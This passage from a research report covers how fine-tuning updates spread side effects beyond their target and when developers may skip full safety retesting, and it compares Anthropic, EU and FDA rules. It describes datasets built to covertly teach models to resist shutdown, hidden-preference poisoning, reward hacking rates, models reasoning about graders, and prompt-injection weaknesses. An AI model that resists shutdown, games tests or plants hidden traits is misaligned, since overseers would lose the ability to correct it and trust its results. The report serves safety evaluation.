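To obtain the coherence scores, an AI agent samples between 100 and 200 of the 1,000 training examples and writes a short report on any patterns that could corrupt a model. A second language model reads the report and a sample of the data. It scores each failure mode from 0 to 100, with high scores for data that would teach a stable trait and low scores for scattered mistakes. The forecaster then measures each signal in standard deviations from its average and computes the probability of a shift as

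$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = -1.97 + 0.96f + 2.40g - 0.50c - 0.19s.$$

If all four signals are average, the forecast is 12%. It rises to 48% for a dataset one standard deviation above average in both breadth and coherence, which nearly always rise and fall together, and drops to 5% for an average dataset and a failure mode one standard deviation rarer than usual.

Breadth is the largest of the coherence scores, so the two signals carry almost the same information, and the forecaster did just as well without coherence. The negative weight on coherence therefore doesn't mean that data aimed at a failure makes it less likely. The large weight on breadth is more informative, because datasets with a high breadth score tended to raise many failure modes at once (correlation 0.79), as the persona account would predict.

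### What a forecast of 0.80 is worth

The forecaster's Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0), was 0.134. Lower is better, and always forecasting 22% would score about 0.17. On a test set with equal numbers of shifts and non-shifts, the forecaster classified 69.7% correctly.

Suppose the forecasts are equally accurate for cases with and without a shift. With a starting rate of 22%, a forecast of "no shift" lowers the probability of a shift to about 11%, and a forecast of "shift" raises it to about 40%. That difference would help a developer decide which updates to test hardest, but a remaining risk of 11% per failure mode is far too high to justify skipping the tests.

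The forecaster's predictions also depend mostly on the data. It scored 0.74 without reading the dataset, but three of its four signals are the same whichever model the developer trains, and the fourth, susceptibility, was too weak to be reliable. Chen and colleagues describe the system as mainly an estimator of how hazardous a dataset is. It does little to explain why a dataset that was harmless for one model might not be for another. Such differences between models accounted for up to 40% of the variation.

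Multiple-choice answers are a proxy for behaviour in conversation, but one experiment suggests that filtering training data can improve the answers without measurably improving the behaviour. The team used their forecasts to remove about a quarter of a 1,000-example chat dataset before fine-tuning, which reduced misaligned multiple-choice answers on all four models they tried. They then had another AI system hold conversations of up to 30 turns with GPT-4.1 and rate its behaviour from 1 to 10, where higher is more concerning. GPT-4.1 scored 2.82 before fine-tuning, 2.95 after training on the full dataset and 2.91 after training on the filtered one. The last two scores are statistically indistinguishable.

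### Trained values and tested values

Developers often describe an update by the trait it is meant to instil, such as candour or warmth. A table of how training each trait affected every other trait would let them look up the likely side effects. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, built such a table for 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave.

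They trained separate copies of four open base models on each of 49 values, then tested every copy on all 66 values using 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. They trained with supervised fine-tuning and with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the better of two replies. Each entry in the table records how much of the possible change took place. If a model acted on a value in 60% of the relevant scenarios before training and 80% afterwards, it closed half the gap to 100%, and the entry is 0.5. If the rate fell to 30%, halfway to 0%, the entry is −0.5.

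Liu and colleagues then tested whether they could have predicted the table before training. They measured the similarity of each pair of values in several ways and checked whether training on one value had a more positive effect on the values most similar to it. When they compared written descriptions of the values, the rank correlation with the measured effects was only 0.05. When they compared the model's activations while it acted for and against each value, the correlation reached 0.45. The highest correlation any such similarity measure can reach is about 0.89, because it gives each pair the same score in both directions, whereas training on value A can affect B differently from the way training on B affects A.

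The first result weakens the reference-class argument as developers would usually make it. A reviewer who expects two updates to have similar side effects because both "made the model more supportive" is relying on the kind of comparison that scored 0.05. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which training for empathy made models more likely to promote conspiracy theories, an effect the word "empathy" would not suggest. Comparing activations works much better, though a correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the rankings. It can help a developer decide which values to test first, but it can't show that any particular value stayed within a limit.

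The team also found that different models arrange the values in similar ways. They built a similarity map from activations for each of the eight combinations of base model and training method, and the average correlation between two maps was 0.84. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to apply one model's results to another. But the maps are used to predict the effects of training and are only moderately related to the measured effects, so two models could have nearly identical maps and still respond differently to the same update.

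### Imitating an update without training

Another approach is to imitate the update on the previous model without changing its weights. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, run the previous model on the training examples, average its last-token activations across them, and add a multiple of that average to the activations while the model answers test questions. Forecasting the effects of an update to Qwen3-14B this way took about 450 seconds on one GPU, compared with 1,708 to 2,519 seconds for fine-tuning.

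They tested this on datasets that look harmless but carry a hidden preference, such as one for pandas. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named the preferred thing when asked for a favourite animal, leader or place.

| Hidden preference | Before training | After training | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
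| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no trace of the hidden preferences in any of these datasets, so even predicting the direction of an effect correctly is an achievement. The forecasts for pandas and Reagan had the right direction but were too small, by a factor of seven for Reagan. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, named pandas 63.4% of the time after training, against a forecast of 23.2%. The New York forecast had the wrong direction. Training on comparison data without the hidden preference also cut the share of answers that named New York, to 0.8%, so even the control dataset had a large effect outside its apparent subject.

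The safety forecasts erred in both directions. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-14B gave unsafe replies to 40.75% of attack prompts. Fine-tuning on harmless instructions that never mentioned safety raised the rate to 44.85%, below the forecast of 52.10%. Fine-tuning on insecure code raised it to 45.40%, slightly above the forecast of 44.85%.

Wang and colleagues also chose the multiple that gave the best result, which a developer forecasting a new update couldn't do. In the tests they report, the forecast peaked at a multiple of about 2, and at 3 the model began to produce nonsense. In the Reagan experiment, no setting would have come close to 98.4%. A locality claim needs an upper limit on the update's effects, so an underestimate is the dangerous kind of error. The method is better suited to listing behaviours to test.

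### Side effects of activation steering

In activation steering, a developer adds a direction to a model's activations at run time to strengthen or weaken a behaviour. Steering doesn't change the weights, so it isn't an update in the sense used here, but it resembles what fine-tuning does according to the persona account. It is quick to repeat, so researchers can measure far more side effects than they could by retraining. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered each of three open models (4 to 12 billion parameters) towards about 50 behaviours and scored the replies on 67 behaviours.

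Steering one behaviour significantly affected the other in 33% to 50% of the pairs tested, and a typical effect moved the score by 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale. Many effects differed depending on which behaviour was steered. For example, steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more often, while steering it towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough.

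Ong and colleagues found no support for the common practice of treating low similarity between a steering direction and the refusal direction as a sign that steering won't affect refusals. Across all behaviours, the similarity between two directions explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

One forecaster of steering side effects uses only ordinary, unsteered text. It uses a matrix W, fitted to the model's normal activations, to estimate what an added direction v becomes by a later layer, and then applies a linear probe w for the behaviour in question. The predicted side effect is (Wv)·w. Among the tenth of cases with the largest predicted effects, the forecaster was right 68% to 78% of the time about whether the behaviour would rise or fall, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common outcome.

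Where past cases existed, they gave even better predictions. When the researchers steered towards a new behaviour, they could predict its side effects by copying those of the most similar behaviour they had already measured. These predictions had a rank correlation of 0.47 to 0.52 with the measured effects, compared with 0.35 to 0.39 for the forecaster. Two halves of the same measurement, made with different prompts, had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.91. Similarity between directions predicted side effects poorly by itself, but was fairly good for choosing which past case to use. Even the best past case left about three quarters of the variation in the rankings unexplained.

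### Ordinary-looking data with side effects

All of these forecasts rely on the data, or a precedent, containing some clue to the update's effects. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, looked for datasets with as few clues as possible. They picked eight unwanted or odd behaviours, including recommending self-harm, resisting shutdown and talking as if it were the nineteenth century. For each, they searched for sets of about 150 ordinary question-and-answer examples that would produce it in Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model.

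One search method repeatedly edited written specifications of datasets and kept those that scored best on the side effect, on how natural the data looked and on how hard the effect was to foresee. Another trained a model to rewrite real training data to encourage the behaviour. Two others used a model that secretly had the trait, one to write new examples and the other to select existing ones. The searches produced 9,119 candidates, and 6,575 still raised the target behaviour when a stronger AI judge scored the results.

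Judges rated many of these datasets as natural as real post-training data. The examples in one are everyday questions unrelated to emotion, yet the model fine-tuned on it apologizes repeatedly when criticized. When three frontier models tried to pick each dataset's side effect from the list of eight, all three were wrong for 20% of the datasets.

Twenty-one machine-learning researchers also read a selection of 64 datasets and guessed which of the eight behaviours each would produce. Most of the datasets produced more than one, so a random guess would have been right half the time. The researchers were right in 63% of trials, and a frontier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in 86%. The model's lead is partly due to the scoring, which accepted any behaviour the dataset produced. The model named the behaviour that the search had aimed for in 57% of trials, and when it missed, it usually answered "resisting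 shutdown", which two thirds of the datasets produced. When only the behaviour aimed for counts as correct, the researchers scored 21%, where chance is 12.5%.

The 86% looks hard to reconcile with the 0.48 to 0.65 that directly prompted frontier models scored in Chen and colleagues' benchmark. The most likely explanation is that the two studies asked different questions. Ye and colleagues told their forecasters that each dataset had a side effect and asked which one it was. Chen and colleagues asked whether a given behaviour would rise at all, on a given model, by more than that model's normal drift. A developer who wants to claim that an update is local has to answer the question Chen and colleagues asked.

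The 6,575 datasets refute the rule that instruction data which looks normal has only local effects. They don't show how often ordinary data has non-local effects, because the researchers searched for such datasets and their methods discarded whatever failed to produce the behaviour, so the total mostly reflects how long the search ran. The rule may still hold nearly always for a developer who assembles training data in good faith, and a record of past updates is the right way to find out how often it does. Such a record is much less useful when a customer or contractor supplies the data, because someone who wants a hidden effect can run the same search, and the good record of earlier customers isn't evidence of that person's intentions.

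The side effects were often modest, and some vanished when the researchers fine-tuned on the same dataset again. If repeating an identical update can give a different result, finding no side effects in one run of a merely similar update is weak evidence that a new update's effects will be local.

### New models, reinforcement learning and unmeasured behaviours

A developer's next update usually starts from a newer model than any in the record. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned five other models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on each dataset in their collection, and 72% produced the target behaviour in all five. The figure was 53% for the most surprising datasets, which none of the three AI auditors had guessed. Chen and colleagues' forecaster also worked on unseen models, although its AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90 depending on which models and datasets they held out. All of their target models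 were weaker than the frontier models they used as forecasters.

Finding a side effect in a small model seems to be a good reason to expect one in a larger model, but finding none is much weaker evidence that the larger model will have none. Side effects found in a 1.7-billion-parameter model usually appeared in larger models too. However, training on insecure code affected GPT-4o but barely affected GPT-4o-mini.

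The evidence has a larger gap for reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues and Ye and colleagues studied only supervised fine-tuning, and Liu and colleagues added only DPO, which also learns from a fixed set of examples. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own answers, so an auditor has no finished dataset to read beforehand. Broad shifts do occur there, as in a 2025 study by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, cited by Liu and colleagues, in which models that learned to cheat for reward in a production setting became broadly misaligned. Chen and colleagues suggest making forecasts at early checkpoints but have not tried it. Until someone does, a developer who relies on precedents for a reinforcement learning update should count only earlier reinforcement learning updates, and few developers have many.

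Effects on behaviours that nobody has measured are even harder to forecast. Chen and colleagues' forecaster couldn't do without one signal, the base rate, which doesn't exist for a behaviour that past tests left out. They propose using the breadth score alone to warn of unknown failures, but also leave this for later work. Ong and colleagues forecast effects on a behaviour they had not measured before, with a rank correlation of 0.27 to 0.37, but they needed a definition of the behaviour and scored examples of it to train the probe.

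In Ye and colleagues' human study, only an eighth of the datasets came from searches aimed at resistance to shutdown, but two thirds of all the datasets produced it. The team found this because they already had a test for it. The nineteenth-century persona was on their list because earlier researchers had come across it in the model trained on old bird names. A developer's own record is also limited to the effects it tested for. OpenAI's tests before April 2025 did not measure sycophancy, so no number of GPT-4o updates passing them could show whether the next one would be sycophantic.

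## Arguing for partial re-evaluation in practice

Anthropic has published its reasons for repeating only part of its safety testing on two releases, Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026. Both arguments depend on how capable the new model is, not on the rank of the update, its KL divergence from the previous model or a comparison of activations.

### Claude Opus 4.1

Anthropic released Opus 4.1 about three months after Claude Opus 4, which it had tested comprehensively. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), its framework for managing catastrophic risks, contained the rule on when to repeat such testing. The company had to do so if a new model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had tested comprehensively, which meant that at least one of these conditions held:

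- On automated tests in risk-relevant domains, the model had improved by the equivalent of a fourfold rise in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as extra computing power.
- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated.

Anthropic counted fine-tuning in calendar months because it could not measure the effect more precisely. If neither condition held, the policy required no further testing, although the officer in charge of the policy could still order a full assessment.

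The six-month limit is a rough safeguard against many small updates adding up to a large one. But neither condition concerns what a model tends to do. Fine-tuning on insecure code can make a model broadly misaligned, yet it would probably meet neither condition.

According to Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), Opus 4.1 met neither condition, so the company's tests for catastrophic risks were voluntary and fully automated. Anthropic ran no trials with human participants and no expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model. It also skipped new tests by government partners because it considered their assessments of Opus 4 still relevant.

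Anthropic separately wrote that, because of how it had constructed Opus 4.1, it expected the model's behavioural traits to be much like those of Opus 4. It did not say what about the construction justified this. Because it expected similar traits, it ran only a lightweight check for unexpected large shifts. An auditing agent based on Opus 4 held 1,160 simulated conversations with each of the two models, built on 290 scenarios, and a model scored the conversations on eight traits.

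The clearest difference was that Opus 4.1 cooperated with egregious misuse, such as requests for help with weapons, about 25% less often. Anthropic also ran ordinary refusal tests and measured reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to satisfy the letter of a task but not its purpose.

| Measure | Opus 4 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless replies to requests that break the usage policy | 97.27% | 98.76% |
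| Refusals of harmless requests on sensitive topics | 0.05% | 0.08% |
| Hacking on coding tasks prone to it, judged by a classifier | 9% | 12% |
| Hacking on the same tasks, judged by hidden tests | 13% | 14% |
| Hacking on impossible tasks | 51% | 52% |
| Hacking on impossible tasks, with an instruction against it | 19% | 18% |
| Hacking in two training environments | 15% and 2% | 10% and 3% |

Both models had the same average hacking rate, but the slight regressions led Anthropic to believe that Opus 4.1 might hack somewhat more in real use. The expectation of similar behaviour was roughly right. Under a limit of 0.1 percentage points, though, the update would not count as local, because harmful replies fell by about 1.5 points. That change was an improvement, and refusals of harmless requests stayed very rare.

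The audit suited its stated purpose of finding large shifts. Anthropic had about four conversations per scenario, so the 1,160 conversations may have amounted to as few as 290 independent trials. If a behaviour had appeared in none of them, the rule of three would put its rate below about 1% with 290 independent trials, or below about 0.3% if all the conversations were independent. The eight traits also didn't include sycophancy, although OpenAI had withdrawn its sycophantic GPT-4o update only three months earlier. After reading a selection of transcripts, Anthropic reported that sycophancy seemed similar in both models.

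An argument that reuses old results also assumes they were correct, and repeating the tests exposed an error in the old results. Anthropic had originally reported that Opus 4 hacked 5% of the impossible tasks when instructed not to, and corrected this to 19%. Comparing the new model's 18% with the original 5% would have wrongly shown a large regression. Skipping the test would have left the wrong figure in place for both models.

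### Claude Opus 4.8 between two assessed models

By May 2026 Anthropic had changed the comparison in its policy. According to the Opus 4.8 system card, Anthropic must publish a risk analysis for any model "significantly more capable" than all the models whose risks it has publicly analysed. The most capable of these was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had assessed with human trials and expert red-teaming but had not released for general access.

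Anthropic argued that Opus 4.8's capabilities lay between those of Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. On its capability index, which combines scores from many tests, Opus 4.7 scored 154.1, Opus 4.8 155.5 and Mythos Preview 158.3. Anthropic computed these scores from 11 evaluations instead of its usual 25. It then ran only automated tests for chemical and biological risks. It also ran no new staff survey on whether the model could replace its researchers, and carried over its conclusion that Mythos Preview could not.

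Opus 4.8 did not score lower than Mythos Preview on every test, however. Anthropic discussed two exceptions:

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | Anthropic's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting DNA fragments past synthesis companies' screening | 7 of 10 pathogens | 0 of 10 | The grading script wrongly penalised a reasonable approach by Mythos Preview |
| Ranking RNA sequences by predicted function (correlation with the true ranking) | 0.786 | 0.768 | Only the ranking of the best sequences matters in practice, where Opus 4.8 scored −0.029 and Mythos Preview 0.214 |

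Both explanations are plausible. But Anthropic introduced the measure for the best sequences in the same system card that used it to explain away the higher score. Readers would have more reason to trust the comparison if the company had chosen the measure before seeing the results.

The argument still bounds capability fairly well, because many skills improve together. A model that is weaker on most difficult tasks is unlikely to be much stronger on one dangerous task. The exceptions above show that this is only a tendency, but testers can look for other exceptions by pushing the model to perform as well as it can.

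Dispositions can't be ordered this way. A model can be more capable than one predecessor, less capable than another, and less honest than both. Opus 4.8 scored only 1.4 points above Opus 4.7 on the index, but it was far more vulnerable to prompt injection in computer use and did better on most measures of honesty, two changes the index does not predict.

For this reason Anthropic tested the new model's dispositions directly. Its automated audit included scenarios built from real coding sessions that offered good opportunities to undermine the company's safety work. Opus 4.8 reasoned more than earlier models about how graders would score it, so a good test result might partly reflect awareness of being tested. When Anthropic used activation steering to make test scenarios seem more realistic, it saw modest increases in deception and cooperation with misuse, but none in self-preservation or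 power-seeking.

Lower capability still matters to this part of the argument, because it limits how much harm a bad disposition can do. Opus 4.8 was much worse than Mythos Preview at acting covertly, for example. But the existing risk analysis didn't cover every use of Opus 4.8. It was going on general release, so Anthropic added an analysis of its use by other AI developers and by governments. An old analysis may not cover a new model that more people can use, even if the new model is weaker in every respect.

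Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, calls for more than a capability comparison when a misaligned model could do serious damage. The company commits to regular Risk Reports that describe its models' capabilities and propensities, its monitoring and the overall risk. It also recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that its systems will not carry out catastrophic sabotage. This argument may rely heavily on limited capability at first, but will later probably need evidence that the models lack the propensity to deceive or sabotage.

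A footnote allows one analysis to cover a broad category of models, so a developer need not write a new one for each release. This is in effect an argument about a whole class of updates, and the class must be defined by dispositions as well as capability. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary on the February 2026 version, notes that Risk Reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" models

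The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to meet their obligations under the AI Act. The European Commission says the safety chapter concerns only the few companies that provide the most advanced models. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the English text.

The Code requires a full risk assessment before a provider puts a model on the market. The provider must repeat the assessment if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its reasons for judging the risks acceptable, such as further post-training that materially changes the model's capabilities or propensities. If the provider makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before release, but it can reuse the parts of the old one that are still appropriate.

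A developer can't always know whether an update has materially changed a model's propensities before testing the updated model. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey on robots and other physical AI systems, argues that evidence for one configuration cannot be presumed valid after a material change. The same difficulty remains, because someone must first decide whether the change is material.

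The Code also lets a provider do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model. The reference model must either predate the Code or have completed the full assessment, and the provider must know enough about its design and behaviour. The comparison applies separately to each kind of risk, and the newer model has to meet three conditions:

- The provider foresees no materially different way in which the risk could arise.
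- The model's scores on light benchmarks of general and risk-specific capabilities are no higher than the reference model's, apart from a negligible margin of error and minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
- The provider knows of no difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that could be expected to raise the risk materially.

If the model meets these conditions, the provider does not need to bring in independent external evaluators for that risk. If the model later loses its reference model, the provider has six months to find another or complete the assessments it skipped.

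The conditions require the provider to measure capabilities, but for propensities the provider need only be unaware of any relevant difference. The Code also asks for a wide safety margin to reflect uncertainty, and the provider must have no other reasonable grounds to suspect a higher risk. Even so, a provider that has tested only capabilities could honestly be unaware of any change in propensities.

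### The FDA's plans for medical devices

US regulators let manufacturers of medical devices agree on a plan for updates in advance. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) final guidance on such plans for devices that use AI. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that a manufacturer with an authorised plan can make the changes it covers without a new marketing application for each one.

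StarFish Medical's *Understanding the FDA's New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software* lists the three parts of a predetermined change control plan: a description of the modifications, a protocol for making them, and an assessment of their impact. Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* reports that the protocol covers how the manufacturer will develop, validate and implement the changes. Any change outside the plan still needs FDA review.

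The main advantage over Anthropic's and the EU's approaches is that the manufacturer chooses its tests before the update exists, so it can't pick a measure that happens to favour the result. The approach also suits a device with one stated purpose better than a general assistant. For example, a manufacturer can test most of what matters about a device that finds fractures in X-rays by measuring its accuracy on different groups of patients.

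The table compares the reasons each set of rules allows for testing less.

| Rules | When the developer may test less | Closest of the four grounds | Treatment of disposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy in 2025 | Capability has risen less than the equivalent of fourfold compute, and less than six months of fine-tuning has accumulated | None | Not part of the trigger |
| Anthropic's policy in 2026 | The model is not significantly more capable than models with a published risk analysis | Past results, on a stronger model | Risk Reports describe propensities |
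| EU Code of Practice | Capability scores are no higher than a reference model's, with no known reason to expect more risk | Past results, on the reference model | No known harmful difference |
| FDA change plans | The change and its tests follow a plan the FDA has authorised | None in particular | Depends on the tests in the plan |

A low rank, a small KL divergence or unchanged activations are not sufficient under any rule in the table, though a developer could offer them as supporting evidence. But under the EU Code, a large shift in activations might count as a known difference. Past results are the closest to a ground allowed under the rules, but they come from a single earlier model and mostly concern its capability.

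### An update trained on tax forms

The following argument uses all of these rules. Suppose a developer wants its model to help accountants fill in tax forms. The developer's own accountants write 5,000 examples, each with a client's documents, a partly completed form and a reply in the form's layout. The developer trains a rank-8 LoRA adapter on these examples by supervised fine-tuning and does not change the system prompt. The previous model passed the full set of safety tests.

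The training domain is requests to complete, check or explain a tax form. The developer fully tests the model's accuracy on such requests, its financial advice, and whether it helps people evade tax, because the old results no longer apply there.

A developer arguing for partial re-evaluation hopes to skip the tests that need many people, namely expert red-teaming, trials of how much the model helps novices with dangerous tasks, and new external evaluations. The Future of Life Institute's text of the Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations of systemic risk, so the time saved would be large compared with a one-day training run.

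The top claim is that, outside the training domain, the updated model is no more dangerous than the previous one, within stated limits. Six narrower claims support it. The last column shows what the developer assumes but has not measured.

| Safety claim | New evidence | Old evidence reused | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is no better at helping with weapons or cyberattacks | Automated tests of these skills, with the adapter attached to a copy of the previous model that has no refusal training | Expert trials on that copy | The automated tests would register any gain that experts would notice, and the adapter has the same effect on both versions |
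| It refuses harmful requests as reliably | 3,000 new harmful requests, many using known attack methods | None | Attackers won't find a method that works only on the updated model |
| It is no less honest and no more sycophantic | A full rerun of these tests, on tax and other topics | None | The tests cover the forms these failures take in real use |
| No cue makes it behave harmfully | 1,000 open questions, each asked in four formats | None | Any cue resembles the training data |
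| The filters around the model still catch misuse | A rerun of every filter that reads the model's replies or activations | Tests of filters that read only the user's message | Users send the same kinds of message as before |
| Its answers on unrelated topics are about as good as before | Knowledge tests, and the KL divergence from the previous model for each kind of request | Tests of bias and specialist knowledge | The sampled requests represent real ones |

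Reusing any result relies on the developer having measured the previous model correctly. The table omits adapter rank because rank-8 adapters have caused broad misalignment in some experiments.

The evidence for the claim about weapons covers both what the model can do and what it will do. Experts learned what the model knows by testing a version that never refuses, and training on 5,000 tax forms is unlikely to add to that knowledge. Experts who tested the released version also learned how hard it was to persuade the model to help, which an update could change without teaching it anything. The developer can therefore reuse the results from the version that never refuses, but not those from the released version.

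Filters that read activations also need retesting, because the update changes the activations they read. Anthropic uses such filters against cyber misuse. In a test of reproducing known software vulnerabilities, its safeguards cut the success rate from 73.1% to 7.1% for Opus 4.7 and from 78.8% to 1.0% for Opus 4.8. Safeguards that work well on one version may work less well on the next.

### Checks on unrelated behaviour

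The developer asks the 1,000 open questions plainly, with the training examples' system prompt, with a request to answer in form fields, and inside a story about an audit or a client. The developer varies the format because, in some experiments, misalignment appeared only when a prompt resembled the training data. The developer also asks a few hundred questions about dates, prices and recent laws in other fields. Like the model trained on old bird names, one trained on forms from 2023 might answer other questions as if it were still 2023.

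To learn how much harmless training changes a model, the developer also trains 19 control adapters with the same settings on other ordinary datasets. The developer then compares all the adapters' KL divergences on unrelated prompts, and how far they move the activations along known persona directions. If the tax adapter is as harmless as the controls, it has a 1 in 20 chance of producing a larger shift than all of them on a given measure. If it does produce a larger shift, the developer reads the replies to the prompts where the model changed most and tests that area more heavily. This comparison also assumes that the controls are harmless.

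Before training, the developer writes down the findings that would cancel the limited scope and require full testing:

| Check | Finding that requires full testing |
|---|---|
| Skills useful for weapons or cyberattacks | Any score above the previous model's by more than the margin of error |
| Harmful requests | The compliance rate may have risen by more than 1 percentage point, at 95% confidence |
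| Honesty and sycophancy | Either rate may have worsened by more than 1 point, at 95% confidence |
| Open questions | At least two misaligned answers in any one format, confirmed by a human reader |
| Dates and current facts | A consistent tendency to answer as if it were an earlier year |
| Repeat training | Either of two further adapters, trained on the same data with different random seeds, fails any check above |
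| Training data | Any examples of unknown origin, or any example that misleads the client |

These limits are strict enough to catch moderate shifts. If the previous model complies with about 2% of harmful requests and the developer tests each model on 3,000 requests, sampling error adds roughly 0.6 percentage points to the upper bound on the rise. The observed rise therefore has to stay below about 0.4 points. On the open questions, a true misalignment rate of 0.5% in one format would produce at least two bad answers about 96% of the time. At a true rate of 0.1%, the chance is 26%, so the check can't support a claim about behaviour that rare.

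Running many checks also produces false alarms. If the developer runs 20 independent checks, each with a 5% chance of failing by bad luck in the choice of prompts, a harmless update fails at least one of them 64% of the time. The developer can repeat a failed check once on new prompts and cancel the scope only if it fails again, which reduces the overall false alarm rate to about 5%. However, if each check has a 90% chance of detecting a real shift, this procedure will miss the shift about one time in five. For dangerous skills, a developer would be wise to act on the first failure.

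This plan would have caught several known failures. The plain questions would have exposed the insecure-code model, and a format based on the training topics would probably have exposed the one trained on poisoned recipes. The tests of honesty and sycophancy would have been relevant to OpenAI's April 2025 update. The plan would do little against a deliberately planted trigger, so it depends heavily on the accountants having written the data themselves. If a customer supplied the 5,000 examples, the developer would have no good reason to assume that any cue resembles the data, and the argument for limited testing would fail before training began.

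Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the tax adapter would have needed no new tests for catastrophic risk. Under the EU Code, the capability scores and the absence of any known harmful difference could qualify it as similarly safe. The written limits are closer to an FDA plan, and a developer could submit them to an outside reviewer before training. A payroll adapter trained the same way might then fall under the same plan, but a switch to reinforcement learning would not.

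If the payroll adapter replaced the tax adapter, the developer would compare it with the fully tested model. If it were added to the tax adapter, the developer would have to test the two together against that model, because the combination might fail even if each adapter passed alone. The developer would run the full tests again after six months, or sooner if an incident in use contradicted any of the six claims.
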